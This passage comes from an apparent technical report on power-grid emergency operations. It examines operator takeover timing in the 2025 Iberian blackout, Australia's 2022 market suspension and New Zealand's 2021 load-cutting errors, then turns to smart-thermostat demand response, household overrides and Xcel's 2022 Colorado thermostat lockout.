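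Logging also takes time. At 20 seconds each, typing a reason for all 200,000 British actions in June 2026 would have taken about 1,100 hours. The system should record proposals, inputs and actions automatically, and ask for a reason only when the operator departs from the proposal. If that happened once in 20 actions, entering reasons would take about 56 hours a month. The list of reasons has to be short enough to use under pressure, and someone has to check a sample of the entries against the outage and voltage records, or operators will soon start choosing whichever reason is quickest to enter.

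## Taking over in an emergency

In an emergency, operators may have to take over some or all of the controller's work before equipment disconnects or customers lose power, often in conditions that the controller's designers did not plan for. They may not have time to correct a mistake, whereas an operator who adds too many megawatts to the evening forecast can remove some in the next run.

A takeover has six stages. The operator notices that something is wrong, diagnoses it, decides what to do and communicates the decision. Someone then acts on it, and the equipment has to respond. The takeover works only if all this takes less time than the grid has left:

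notice + diagnose + decide + communicate + act + respond < margin ÷ rate of loss

The margin is the distance between present conditions and serious harm, and the rate of loss is how fast that margin shrinks. Suppose voltage is 10 kilovolts below the level at which power stations disconnect, and is rising by 1 kilovolt a minute. The operator then has ten minutes to act. If it takes one minute to notice the problem, three to diagnose it, one to decide what to do, two to make a telephone call and one to carry out the switching, the operator finishes with two minutes to spare. If voltage rises by 5 kilovolts a minute, the first power station disconnects after two minutes, while the operator is still diagnosing the problem.

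Training and better displays can shorten the early stages of a takeover, such as noticing a fault. In Ohio in 2003, operators took almost an hour and a half to realise that their alarms had stopped. The last stage depends on machinery, so a quicker decision doesn't shorten the time a cold power station needs to start.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on a 49-member panel's findings, describes it as the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

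Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars. A local surplus raises voltage and a shortage lowers it. A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power:

Net reactive output of a line ≈ Q − X × (P ÷ V)²

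Q is the reactive power the line produces at normal voltage, P is the power it carries, V is the voltage and X is the line's reactance. For a 400-kilovolt line about 100 kilometres long, Q might be 60 megavars and X 30 ohms. When the line carries 1,000 megawatts, it absorbs about 130 megavars more than it produces. At 500 megawatts, it produces about 13 megavars more than it absorbs. Halving the flow therefore adds roughly 140 megavars to the grid and raises the voltage.

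In the half hour before the collapse, power flows and voltages twice began to swing back and forth. The first swing, from 12:03 to 12:08, mainly affected Spain and Portugal, and in the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, large parts of the European grid moved against each other (Power Magazine, *Anatomy of a Blackout*). Swings like these can pull a grid apart if they grow. The Spanish and French operators followed their common protocol by switching on extra lines, reducing the flow between the two countries, and setting the direct-current link between them to carry a fixed amount of power (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

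These measures stopped the swings. According to Power Magazine, the reduced exports and reconnected lines also raised voltage, which is consistent with the formula. Lower exports reduce the load on the lines, while each extra line adds reactive power and takes some load off the others. Voltages were still within Spain's limits afterwards.

Spanish operators lower voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which they connect and disconnect by hand. They had disconnected some of the reactors because voltage was low during the swings, and then had to reconnect them. According to ENTSO-E, reactors helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, when about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. The operators could not connect the rest in time, because someone has to decide on each switching and carry it out.

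From 12:32:00, voltages rose at many points. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If such plants absorb 20 megavars for every 100 megawatts, a cut of 500 megawatts removes 100 megavars of absorption when the grid needs more. Small wind and solar plants reduced output by another 208 megawatts, and the net demand of local networks rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop panels disconnected.

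At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across several provinces within the next two seconds. Each loss removed more absorption and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:24 the last link to France stopped carrying power. That was 84 seconds after the voltage began to rise and 27 seconds after the first large loss.

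No control room could have completed six stages by hand in that time. The operators could hardly have seen the first loss coming, either. Gouverneur gives the voltage on the main-grid side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts, which is below both Portugal's limit of 420 and Spain's limit of 435. The transformer's protection probably measured a higher voltage on the power station's side.

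The automatic fallback worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had prepared it for a different failure. It disconnects customers when frequency falls, which is right when generation is short. But customers' demand also absorbs reactive power and loads the lines, so disconnecting them tends to raise voltage further.

### The ten minutes before the voltage rise

The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Operators therefore had a useful chance to act between about 12:22, when the second swing ended, and 12:32. It is harder to judge whether they should have reconnected more reactors in those ten minutes, because a third swing might have brought low voltage again, and each additional reactor would then have lowered it further.

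The operators also lacked information they needed. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, said its daily planning assumed that all power stations would meet their voltage obligations. Several large conventional stations did not. According to pv magazine, operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what the plants delivered. An operator who believed the plan would have overestimated the margin and seen less reason to hurry.

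Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) records Red Eléctrica's insistence that it "did not fail". The panel's mandate excluded blame, and the operators may well have followed every procedure. But Bialek (2026) notes that the voltage rise was not unexpected, and lists the manual reactors among the technical reasons for the slow response. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that some plant owners had no fault recordings, so the exact order of some events will probably remain unknown. The conclusion about manual switching still holds, because switching by hand takes minutes and the events unfolded in seconds.

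According to Power Magazine, the panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, power stations that respond to voltage instead of holding a fixed ratio, and emergency schemes that react to fast voltage changes. It also recommends measuring devices that detect swings and trigger prompt corrective action. Enlit reports a more cautious recommendation on the reactors, that grid operators analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach. All the recommendations are voluntary.

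Some caution is reasonable, because if twenty reactors respond to the same high voltage at once, they may push it too low. Engineers therefore have to stagger the reactors' delays. Operators would then set the thresholds and delays in advance, when they have time to study them, and supervise the result. The Dallas agencies did the same with their diversion plans, deciding on them ahead of time.

### Too many manual orders in Australia

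Australian operators had days to act in June 2022, and nobody lost power involuntarily, but the operators' own interventions became too numerous to manage. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid and the wholesale market in the east and south of the country. According to AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), the trouble began with expensive fuel, cold weather and power stations out of service. By 14 June, about 6,600 megawatts of capacity at large plants was unavailable, equal to a fifth of the highest winter demand.

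Australian rules cap the price of electricity after a week of very high prices. In 2022, the cap took effect when the five-minute prices over seven days added up to A$1,359,100, an average of A$674 per megawatt-hour. It limited the price to A$300 per megawatt-hour. Queensland reached the threshold on the evening of 12 June, and New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia reached it a day later.

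Gas had been trading at A$30 to A$50 per gigajoule. A plant that burns 10 gigajoules to produce a megawatt-hour spends A$400 on fuel when gas costs A$40, so under the cap it loses at least A$100 on every megawatt-hour. Owners withdrew capacity from the market, and AEMO's chief executive later put the amount at roughly a quarter of the mainland fleet. Some plants were also short of coal, gas or diesel and had to conserve fuel. The Australian Energy Council's *AEMO Market Suspension Report* (2022), an industry body's commentary, blames the price cap for making a tight situation much worse. The industry has an interest in higher caps, but the timing supports this claim, since offers fell soon after each cap took effect.

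AEMO responded with directions, which are orders to a company to make a plant available. It directed 260 megawatts on 12 June, 3,544 on 13 June, about 4,900 on 14 June and 4,945 on 15 June. For each direction, staff had to find out how much fuel the plant had, how long it took to start and how fast it could raise output. They then entered limits into the dispatch software so it would use the plant as intended.

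How quickly a takeover works may depend little on the operator, as the morning of 13 June shows. An unforecast shortage of reserves appeared in Queensland at 06:00, and AEMO issued its first direction immediately. By 07:30 it had directed 938 megawatts, but many of the plants did not begin to raise output until about 06:55. The operators had noticed the shortage, decided what to do and communicated it within minutes, then waited most of an hour for the machinery to respond. From 06:30 to 07:30 the main link from New South Wales carried more than its secure limit, so the loss of one large power station could have caused a voltage collapse. Cutting off customers would have taken about 15 minutes, and AEMO judged that it would not have ended the problem much sooner.

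As directions accumulated, they began to conflict. Suppose an operator fixes plant A at 300 megawatts and orders plant B to produce at least 200, but the line that serves both can carry only 450. No solution satisfies all three limits. The software first tries to relax one of them automatically, and if this fails, staff must resolve the conflict by hand to set a price. They normally do this for one or two five-minute intervals a year, but in June 2022 about 200 intervals needed it within three days. At times, 50 per cent of intervals had such conflicts, according to AEMO's *Market suspension FAQs June 2022* (2022).

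The pricing rules also kept the crisis going. While directions were in force, AEMO had to calculate what the price would have been without them. So little capacity was on offer that the calculated price for New South Wales was the maximum of A$15,100 in 56 per cent of intervals. These theoretical prices counted towards the weekly total, which kept rising. The cap therefore stayed in place, owners had no reason to return their plants to the market, and AEMO had to issue further directions.

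AEMO suspended the market from 14:05 on 15 June and used a published schedule of prices instead. The dispatch software kept running, but it carried out a plan that people had prepared up to 24 hours ahead. A dedicated team tried to tell generators by early afternoon whether to expect directions the next day. The suspension relieved staff of the impossible price calculations and let them make more decisions before they became urgent, but it did not reduce the number of directions. Notices about directions peaked at 110 on 17 June, an average of one every 13 minutes, out of 483 over the whole period.

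Even then, the software sometimes broke the limits operators set on a plant's output, to relieve a line or cover a shortage. From about 16 June, operators mostly used a stronger type of limit, which holds a plant at its last measured output and is intended for plants that fail to follow instructions. An operator who takes over therefore needs to know which manual instructions the controller can still override.

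### A rarely used tool in New Zealand

On the evening of 9 August 2021, electricity demand in New Zealand reached a record high. Wind output fell, and weed blocked the water intakes of a hydroelectric station. Transpower, which operates the grid, had warned at 13:02 of a possible shortage and declared an emergency at 17:10. At 18:47 it told the distributors, which run local networks, to cut demand by 1 per cent, or about 70 megawatts.

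The distributors reached the target within six minutes. By 19:08 demand had fallen by 228 megawatts, more than three times what Transpower had asked for, partly because the evening peak was passing. A minute later Transpower sent 33 recipients individual limits, calculated by a tool that shares out power cuts.

The *Immediate assurance review of the 9 August 2021 demand management event* (2021), by the Electricity Authority, the industry regulator, traces the errors in the limits to the tool's data and to how staff used the tool. The tool divides cuts according to each network's annual consumption, but nobody had loaded new consumption data since 2017. Staff discovered this earlier in 2021 and ran an update, but it failed and nobody checked whether it had worked.

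On the night, staff noticed that large industrial customers were distorting the results and tried to exclude them. They removed some from the list of recipients but left their demand in the total, a mistake that the screen does not show. For example, if the tool has to cut 10 per cent from a factory using 200 megawatts and two networks using 500 and 300, the correct cuts for the networks are 50 and 30 megawatts. If the operator removes the factory from the list but not from the total, the networks also have to share its 20 megawatts, and their cuts rise to 62.5 and 37.5.

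Several people could have caught the errors, but nobody had a clear duty to do so. After software changes, testers checked that the tool produced results, but not that the results were right. The control room's procedure included a step called "sanity check results" with no guidance on what to look for. The tool was at least 14 years old. Staff had used it about a dozen times in the previous year for local problems, but outside training they had never used it for the whole country. Its success on local problems gave them some reason to trust it, but not for a nationwide problem.

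A column showing each new limit as a share of current demand would have exposed the fault. The tool gave Wellington Electricity, which was using 551 megawatts, a limit of 430, or 78 per cent of its demand. Unison, which was using 298, got a limit of 192, or 64 per cent, and Northpower, which was using 165, got 207.7, or 126 per cent. Minutes earlier, Transpower had needed only a 1 per cent cut from everyone.

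Distributors did not know how the tool worked, and most treated its output as a command. Those that telephoned reached the grid's switching centres, which passed only some queries to the control room. At 19:26 a switching centre told WEL Networks, which serves part of Waikato, to stay below 224 megawatts. Five minutes later the control room was telling Wellington Electricity and Unison to hold their load steady and ignore the cuts. Nobody passed this advice to all the distributors, so some disconnected more customers while others were restoring hot-water heating.

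About 34,000 customers lost power without warning, more than 17,000 of them in Waikato, according to the Electricity Authority's *9 August 2021 demand management event* (2022). The tool did not cause all of these cuts, because some distributors had already switched off all their hot-water load and disconnected customers to meet the earlier 1 per cent request. But Transpower's corrected calculation gave WEL a limit above its actual demand, so WEL would not have needed to make further cuts. RNZ's *Power blackout probe puts onus on Electricity Authority, Transpower to do better* (2021) reported that a government investigation had concluded the power cuts need not have happened.

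### What to practise

Extra staff would have helped some of these three control rooms much more than others. In Spain, they would have made no difference after 12:32. In Australia, they could have arranged more directions, but each new direction could conflict with those already in force. In New Zealand, one person who knew the tool well might have been enough. A drill therefore has to assess each stage of the takeover separately, because the total time does not show which stage is the slowest or weakest.

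Observers should time each of the six stages separately and compare the total with the time the real grid would allow. If operators cannot meet that limit even when they expect the drill, they will not meet it in an unexpected emergency, so the action needs automatic equipment. The drill should also begin well before the crisis. A drill based on the Iberian blackout, for example, should start at 12:22 rather than 12:32:00, when it would be too late to act, so that operators can practise restoring the reactors.

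New Zealand's staff practised with their tool on a simulator every year. The training taught them to recognise when they needed the tool, produce a result and send it out, but not to doubt the result. Trainers should therefore plant errors, such as a limit above a network's demand or a factory left in the total, and record how many teams notice. If two out of six teams do, the check catches perhaps a third of such errors, although six teams are too few for a precise figure. This gives managers a rough estimate of d, the chance that an operator catches a wrong proposal, which they would otherwise have to guess.

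The companies that receive the orders need to take part in emergency exercises. New Zealand had never held a joint exercise for a supply shortage, and the Electricity Authority recommended one every year. Transpower (2021) accepted all the recommendations. In Europe, the panel on the Iberian blackout recommended regular joint drills of emergency schemes, and joint training in restoring the grid at least every three years. If a control room has five shift teams and only the team on duty takes part, a three-year cycle gives each team one exercise in 15 years. Every team needs a turn in each cycle, even if the outside companies can attend only one session.

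Some of these exercises should take place without ordinary telephones. During the Iberian restoration, voice communication failed at distributors and power stations, although the main grid operators' own systems kept working. When voice communication fails, the communication stage takes far longer than in a drill where everyone answers at once.

### How many manual actions to allow

A control room can estimate its limit before an emergency. Every manual order takes time to arrange, and then more time while it remains in force, because fuel runs low, plants break down and forecasts change:

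Workload = new orders per hour × time to arrange each + orders in force × upkeep per hour

Suppose an order takes 20 minutes to arrange, needs five minutes of attention an hour and lasts six hours. At one new order an hour, six are in force at a time, and the operator spends 20 minutes of each hour arranging the new order and 30 attending to those in force, or 50 minutes in total. An operator who can spare 36 minutes an hour can sustain about 0.7 new orders an hour, with about four in force. Beyond that, the operator starts to neglect either new problems or old orders.

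The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of orders. Four orders form six pairs that might conflict, ten form 45 and thirty form 435. Most pairs will be harmless because the plants are far apart, but someone has to identify the ones that aren't. The number of megawatts directed is a poor measure of this burden. On 15 June 2022 AEMO directed 4,945 megawatts with 48 notices, while two days later it needed 110 notices for about half as much.

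Managers should therefore set a number of orders, and a number of unresolved conflicts, at which the control room changes how it works. AEMO's procedures already included a threshold of this kind, which allows it to suspend the market when manual dispatch instructions affect at least 20 per cent of a region's predicted demand. The directions of 13 June covered 3,500 megawatts in Queensland and New South Wales, or 23 per cent of their combined average demand of about 15,000 megawatts. Not all of these directions were formally manual dispatch instructions, so the threshold did not strictly apply. If AEMO had treated them all as such, it could have suspended the market up to two days earlier. Suspension has a drawback, since prices no longer guide plants and customers, but agreeing on a threshold in advance means staff don't have to debate whether to suspend while they are overloaded.

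Giving everyone the same order also keeps the count down. Transpower's 1 per cent request needed no calculation for each network and worked in six minutes, but it was crude. Some distributors cut off homes while others may still have had water heaters they could switch off. After the event, Transpower suspended the tool for national emergencies and returned to percentages. It also told its staff to use water heating and similar loads before disconnecting anyone. Scoop's *Grid Emergency Resolved* describes a later emergency in which Transpower managed a morning peak with controllable load such as hot water.

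### Handing control back

Returning to automatic control needs the same care as taking over from it. AEMO did it in stages. By 22 June 2022, some large plants had returned to service and the weekly price totals were falling. AEMO published its criteria and ran normal pricing in parallel for 24 hours without applying the results, so that staff could see what the software would have done. At 04:00 on 23 June, after the last price caps had ended, AEMO put the software's prices back into use and cancelled the remaining directions, but the market formally stayed suspended.

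Staff checked three conditions for at least another 24 hours. The software had to keep finding solutions with few conflicts that needed manual work, the number and complexity of directions had to be manageable, and the original problem had to be unlikely to return within a day. AEMO then gave four hours' notice and lifted the suspension at 14:00 on 24 June.

The parallel run missed a fault. Soon after 04:00 on 23 June, the system began to publish prices of zero for reserve services, although the dispatch software was calculating the prices correctly. The fault appeared only when the market was suspended and prices came from the software, which had not happened during the parallel run. AEMO worried that providers would withdraw their reserves if zero prices persisted. It warned the market at 07:11, and an automatic correction was working from about 09:00. Engineers should test the intermediate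 stages of a return as well as its beginning and end, because operators may spend a day or more in them.

Each manual emergency order should also state the condition for cancelling it, and a named person should review the list of orders before the controller resumes. This would cover the Spanish reactors as well as the Australian directions. When an operator disconnects a reactor because voltage is low, the entry should state the voltage at which to reconnect it, and the display should show how much reactor capacity is still waiting to be reconnected.

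Operators should restore power in steps. At 20:20 Transpower allowed distributors to raise demand by 5 per cent, and soon afterwards told them to restore everything except water heating. Vector was to add 50 megawatts every five minutes and WEL 20 megawatts. Water heating followed at 20:39. Heaters that have been off for hours all start at once when power returns, so restoring them with everything else could have created a new peak.

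The threshold for resuming automatic operation should be well below the one for suspending it. If a control room suspended automatic operation at 20 per cent under manual orders and resumed it at 19, a single plant failure could make it switch back and forth several times a day, with the risks of a transition each time. AEMO left a wide gap between the two, suspending the market on a day when it directed almost 5,000 megawatts and lifting the suspension when no directions remained.

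## Letting households refuse demand response

In 2021, New Zealand's networks restored hot water in stages and decided when each household's heater came back on. Smart thermostats, by contrast, usually let households refuse a demand response event, so a utility planning one has to estimate how many homes will drop out and when.

### From notice to rebound

A small pilot in southern Indiana recorded each stage of an event hour by hour. Jackson County REMC, a rural electricity cooperative, and its supplier, Hoosier Energy, gave free thermostats to broadband subscribers and ran ten events in the summer of 2020 and eight the following winter. The number of connected thermostats grew from 41 at the first event to 169 at the last. Dayem and Mercier (2021) analysed the results in *Shifting Space Conditioning Load*.

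The manufacturer, Ecobee, notified the thermostats up to a day ahead. Summer events ran from 5 to 8 pm. By the end of the summer, pre-cooling took place in the half hour before the start, when most thermostats lowered their target temperature by about 4°F (2°C) so that the house would be cool when the event began. At 5 pm they raised the target above its normal level. The rise was usually 4°F in homes that kept the default setting and 2 or 3°F where residents had put more weight on comfort. At 8 pm the targets returned to normal, and the air conditioners worked hard to cool the houses again. The average home's demand changed as follows:

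| Hour | Stage | Change in demand per home (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 pm | Pre-cooling | +0.34 |
| 5–6 pm | Event | −1.36 |
| 6–7 pm | Event | −0.93 |
| 7–8 pm | Event | −0.53 |
| 8–9 pm | Rebound | +0.82 |
| 9–10 pm | Rebound | +0.33 |

Savings shrink during a demand response event because houses warm up to the new thermostat setting and their air conditioners start again, and because some residents get too hot and override the setting.

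Over the whole summer event, including smaller changes before 4 pm and after 10 pm, the average home saved 2.8 kilowatt-hours but used 1.9 more at other times, leaving about a third of the saving. In winter, pre-heating and rebound cancelled out the entire saving. Those events moved consumption away from the morning peak, as the cooperatives wanted, but did not reduce total consumption.

### Refusals, overrides and devices that never respond

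When a resident opts out before a demand response event, the utility has time to plan without that home. When a resident overrides the thermostat during the event, the operator loses a reduction in demand it was already relying on. Other homes contribute nothing even though no one there has refused, because the thermostat has lost its internet connection or its settings conflict with the signal. These homes are still counted as participants.

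In Indiana, the opt-out rate averaged 13 per cent in summer and 6 per cent in winter, counting refusals both before and during events. Of the 126 summer refusals, 90 came after the event had started, often within the first hour. Most of the advance refusals came on 26 August, the second event day in a row, when 21 homes opted out. In winter, slightly more than half of the 80 refusals came before the event, so the utility could have planned for them. The pandemic may have raised all these figures, since about 90 per cent of the thermostats were in "home" mode on summer event afternoons.

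*Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) describes 54 demand response events run in 63 California homes between February 2023 and July 2025 as part of CalFlexHub, a state-funded research programme. For each event, the researchers recorded whether the thermostat completed it, left early, rejected the signal or sent no response. A thermostat rejected a cooling event if it was off or set to heating. One of the two brands also let residents hold a temperature permanently, which blocked any automatic change.

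The homes that kept rejecting signals nearly all belonged to people who set the thermostat by hand, as they would an old one. An evaluation that counts only overrides would miss these homes. Rejections became rarer as the weather got hotter and the share of opt-outs stayed about the same, which is reassuring for a utility that needs the programme most on hot days.

Compliance fell when the researchers tried to control the homes more finely. In spring 2025 they matched the temperature change to each hour's electricity price, which meant sending a new signal every hour and up to seven notifications per event. No thermostat completed every signal on any test day. Bourg and colleagues think residents grew tired of the repeated messages.

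### What makes people override

The strongest evidence on how people live with an automated thermostat comes from a randomised study in Ontario, where most households pay more for electricity at certain hours. In August 2019, Ecobee invited the owners of 1,319 randomly chosen thermostats to turn on a feature that pre-cools the home when power is cheap and lets it warm up when power is expensive. Another 814 owners received no invitation. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* and estimated the feature's effect using the 367 invited households that activated it.

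The feature cut air conditioner running time by about 44 minutes, or 88 per cent, between 11 am and 5 pm. The researchers measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the one the household usually chose, counting only the hours when a sensor detected someone moving. A home at 74°F that is usually set to 72 scores two degrees if someone is there and zero if it is empty. By this measure, discomfort rose by only 0.20 to 0.25 degrees on average. Nearly all of the increase was in the third of homes where people were usually in during the day.

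Households overrode their thermostats on about 5 per cent of summer days. That figure covers all the homes in the study and was about the same before Ecobee sent the invitations, so it mostly reflects how often people turn down a thermostat anyway. Discomfort climbed steeply just before an override, sometimes because someone had come home to a warm house. Few households later turned the feature off.

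These results may not carry over to a utility's demand response events. The Ontario households chose how much the temperature could change and kept the savings of 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. These events usually fall on some of the hottest days of the year and mainly benefit the grid.

*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) used regression to look for predictors of overrides during utility events in about 5,000 homes with Ecobee thermostats. A household's past overrides were an important predictor. Others were indoor and outdoor temperature, season, earlier exposure to events and type of housing, with households in semi-detached houses generally overriding most. A utility can use these correlations to forecast which households will override without knowing why they do.

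People react sooner to larger temperature changes. A thesis on 1,400 single-occupant homes, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications* (2025), found that occupants responded to an 8°F change within a median of 15 minutes and to a 2°F change within 30. A larger change saves more energy at first but leaves less time before residents intervene.

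Bourg and colleagues alternated days with and without pre-cooling, and found slightly more opt-outs and fewer completed events on the pre-cooled days. Utilities often assume that pre-cooling reduces overrides. Some residents said they were more sensitive to the temperature when an event followed pre-cooling, and one noticed a larger swing than usual. Savings held up better in the third hour on pre-cooled days, so pre-cooling may still be worthwhile. The test included only 63 homes, so it casts doubt on the utilities' assumption but doesn't disprove it.

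### Why override rates are not comparable

Published override rates range from 5 to 35 per cent, even among studies that use the same brand of thermostat. Sarran, Gunay and colleagues found a rate of 12.9 per cent among 6,389 North American thermostats (*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, 2021). Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein found about 15 per cent among 403 thermostats in a Southern California programme (*Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior*, 2022). *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, another analysis of Ecobee data, reports 35 per cent.

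The highest opt-out figure for a single utility's own programme comes from a survey of participants in AC Rewards, Xcel Energy's programme in Colorado. Xcel's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes the results, from an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse. In 2020, 20 per cent of participants surveyed after events said they had opted out. Among those who knew there had been an event, the figure was 44 per cent.

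| Source | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blonz and colleagues | Summer days with an override in peak hours, with or without automation | About 5% |
| Dayem and Mercier, winter | Connected thermostats that left a two-hour event, before or during it | 6% |
| Sarran and colleagues | Overrides during events that lasted three hours on average | 12.9% |
| Dayem and Mercier, summer | Connected thermostats that left a three-hour event, before or during it | 13% |
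| Craig and colleagues | Participants who left an event by overriding | About 15% |
| Xcel Energy | Survey respondents who said they had opted out of a four- or six-hour event | 20% |
| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | Events that users overrode | 35% |

Event length accounts for some of the spread. If 13 per cent of homes leave a three-hour event at a steady rate, about 4.5 per cent of those remaining leave each hour, and 24 per cent would leave a six-hour event at the same rate. Weather, the size of the temperature change and the time of day also differ.

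Some programmes lower their opt-out rates by removing customers. According to Bourg and colleagues, California utilities routinely drop participants who often opt out or perform poorly, so those who remain look more willing than the public would be. A rate based only on thermostats that received the signal also leaves out homes that never received it and so contributed nothing.

Survey answers can be unreliable. Guidehouse sent some participants a questionnaire about an event that had never happened, and nearly half of those who replied reported a change in comfort. The 44 per cent figure is also ambiguous, because notices may have prompted people to opt out, or people may have learned of the event only when they went to turn the temperature down.

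### What the operator can count on

To predict how much reduction will remain late in the event, an operator needs the hourly override rate and the share of homes that respond at all:

Delivered reduction = homes × share responding × saving per home × (1 − hourly override rate)^hours

Suppose 10,000 homes each save 1 kilowatt, all of them respond, and 5 per cent of those still taking part override each hour. The reduction is 9.5 megawatts after one hour, 9.0 after two, 8.6 after three and 8.1 after four. An operator who had planned on 10 megawatts for the evening would be 1.9 megawatts short after four hours. If one thermostat in ten had also never received the signal, the reduction at that point would be only 7.3 megawatts.

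The utility would need about 12,300 homes to have 10 megawatts left after four hours, or 13,600 if a tenth of them did not respond. These homes would deliver more than the operator needed in the first hour.

If 10,000 households decide independently whether to leave an event, the total reduction after four hours will usually be within 0.1 megawatts of the forecast. The larger risk is that the same heat reaches all of them and may lead many to leave together. If 8 per cent of the remaining homes leave each hour instead of 5, only 7.2 megawatts remain after four hours. In Indiana, the share of homes leaving a summer event varied from 6 to 23 per cent, so an operator should also plan for days when more homes leave than average.

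The calculation also assumes that a home that overrides returns to normal use. But its air conditioner has to cool a warm house, so for a while the home may use more electricity than if there had been no event. Studies disagree on how much this matters. Bourg and colleagues cite Sarran's finding that in California an opt-out rate of 14.8 per cent cut the total reduction by the same percentage. Craig and colleagues modelled the cooling load and found that overrides by about 15 per cent of participants halved the savings, and that demand in the last hour was higher than it would have been with no participation.

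Rough arithmetic suggests that halving the savings is near the upper end of the plausible range. If 100 homes save 1 kilowatt each and 15 override, 85 kilowatts of savings remain. For the total to fall to 50, each of the 15 would have to use about 2.3 kilowatts more than normal. A 3-kilowatt air conditioner that usually runs a quarter of the time could add that much by running continuously, but only until the house was cool again. The result is easier to explain if the homes that override are the ones that would have saved most.

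Craig and colleagues also estimated that overrides lowered the programme's effective load carrying capability from 34 to 25 per cent. This is a standard measure of how much a resource contributes to having enough power when the grid is short, and they used it to assess the programme's value as a substitute for power stations.

Sacramento's municipal utility, SMUD, has measured how quickly demand reductions fade in its programme of more than 30,000 participants, who can always override. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026) compared participating homes with similar homes outside the programme. In the four-hour events of 2024, the saving averaged 1.32 kilowatts per home in the best hour and 0.34 in the worst. These figures already reflect overrides, so an operator who applied an override rate to them would count the same loss twice.

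SMUD cares most about the worst hour because it determines how much capacity the programme can claim under California's rules for having enough supply. SMUD therefore tried staggering its events, so that some homes started in the first hour and others later. The reduction in the worst hour rose to 0.48 kilowatts, but the average reduction across the event fell from 0.70 to 0.54. Liddell and colleagues point out that the need for a steady reduction comes from the rules and planning software rather than from the grid.

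Operators also have to plan for the end of the event. If the 8,100 homes still taking part in the first example all returned to normal together and rebounded as the Indiana homes did, they would add about 6.7 megawatts to ordinary demand. Demand would rise nearly 15 megawatts from its reduced level within about an hour.

### The Colorado lockout

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy raised the thermostat settings of about 22,000 Colorado customers and for hours prevented them from changing the settings back. All had joined AC Rewards, which paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, confirmed the number and blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

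CPR News (2022) reported that Xcel had adjusted thermostats 35 times in the programme's six years and had always let customers override the change. This time Xcel did not, and it gave no advance warning. One customer, Tony Talarico, found the thermostat in a partner's home locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), with a message about an energy emergency.

Some customers reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. A thermostat locked at 79°F would not cause this by itself, because the air conditioner should start again once the house is warmer than that. Either those thermostats had higher settings or the air conditioners could not keep up. If the air conditioners could not keep up, an override would not have helped much.

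Romine stressed that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control. The enrolment terms, as quoted by TheBlaze, support this. Customers could opt out of events at any time, except that on rare occasions a system emergency could cause an event "that cannot be overridden". Talarico had no idea that this could happen. After 35 events that customers could override, even someone who had read the terms might have forgotten the exception.

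The evaluation of the 2020 season had already found weaknesses in Xcel's communication. Advance notice came only through the thermostat's app, and few participants recalled it, although most new participants expected it by app or email. Guidehouse recommended clearer material on what happens in an event, and marketing that would "promote customer control of devices". It also suggested that Xcel consider a temperature threshold for events. In April 2022, four months before the lockout, Xcel said it would improve communication about events and analyse temperature thresholds that year.

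Poor information cost at least one household money. Denver7 reported in a follow-up that Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley thought the air conditioner had failed when the house reached 80°F and paid $99 for a service call. The technician found nothing wrong.

It is unclear whether the lockout drove people away. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reported more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of the year, over 1,000 of them after the programme opened to Google's Nest thermostats that summer. Most of those nine months came before the lockout, and the figure does not account for people who left. About 4 per cent of participants left each year before the lockout.

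Xcel's later offers put more emphasis on choice. Google told Nest customers in Colorado and Minnesota that they could stop taking part at any time by changing the temperature, though a "critical" event could begin at any hour. On a more recent enrolment page, Xcel promised that customers could "opt out of any event, any time", although terms may differ between states. On 7 August 2025, another hot day with high demand, Xcel asked all its customers to set thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 to 10 pm. In a brief for the Colorado General Assembly, legislative research staff also mention a power plant outage that month.

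### Should a utility be able to lock thermostats?

The case for locking thermostats is strongest when the alternative is a power cut. A house at 79°F is uncomfortable, but a power cut would shut off the air conditioning altogether, along with the refrigerator and any medical equipment. A resident who overrides the setting in such an emergency cools their own home but raises the risk that others will lose power. Participants have also accepted money to help at these times.

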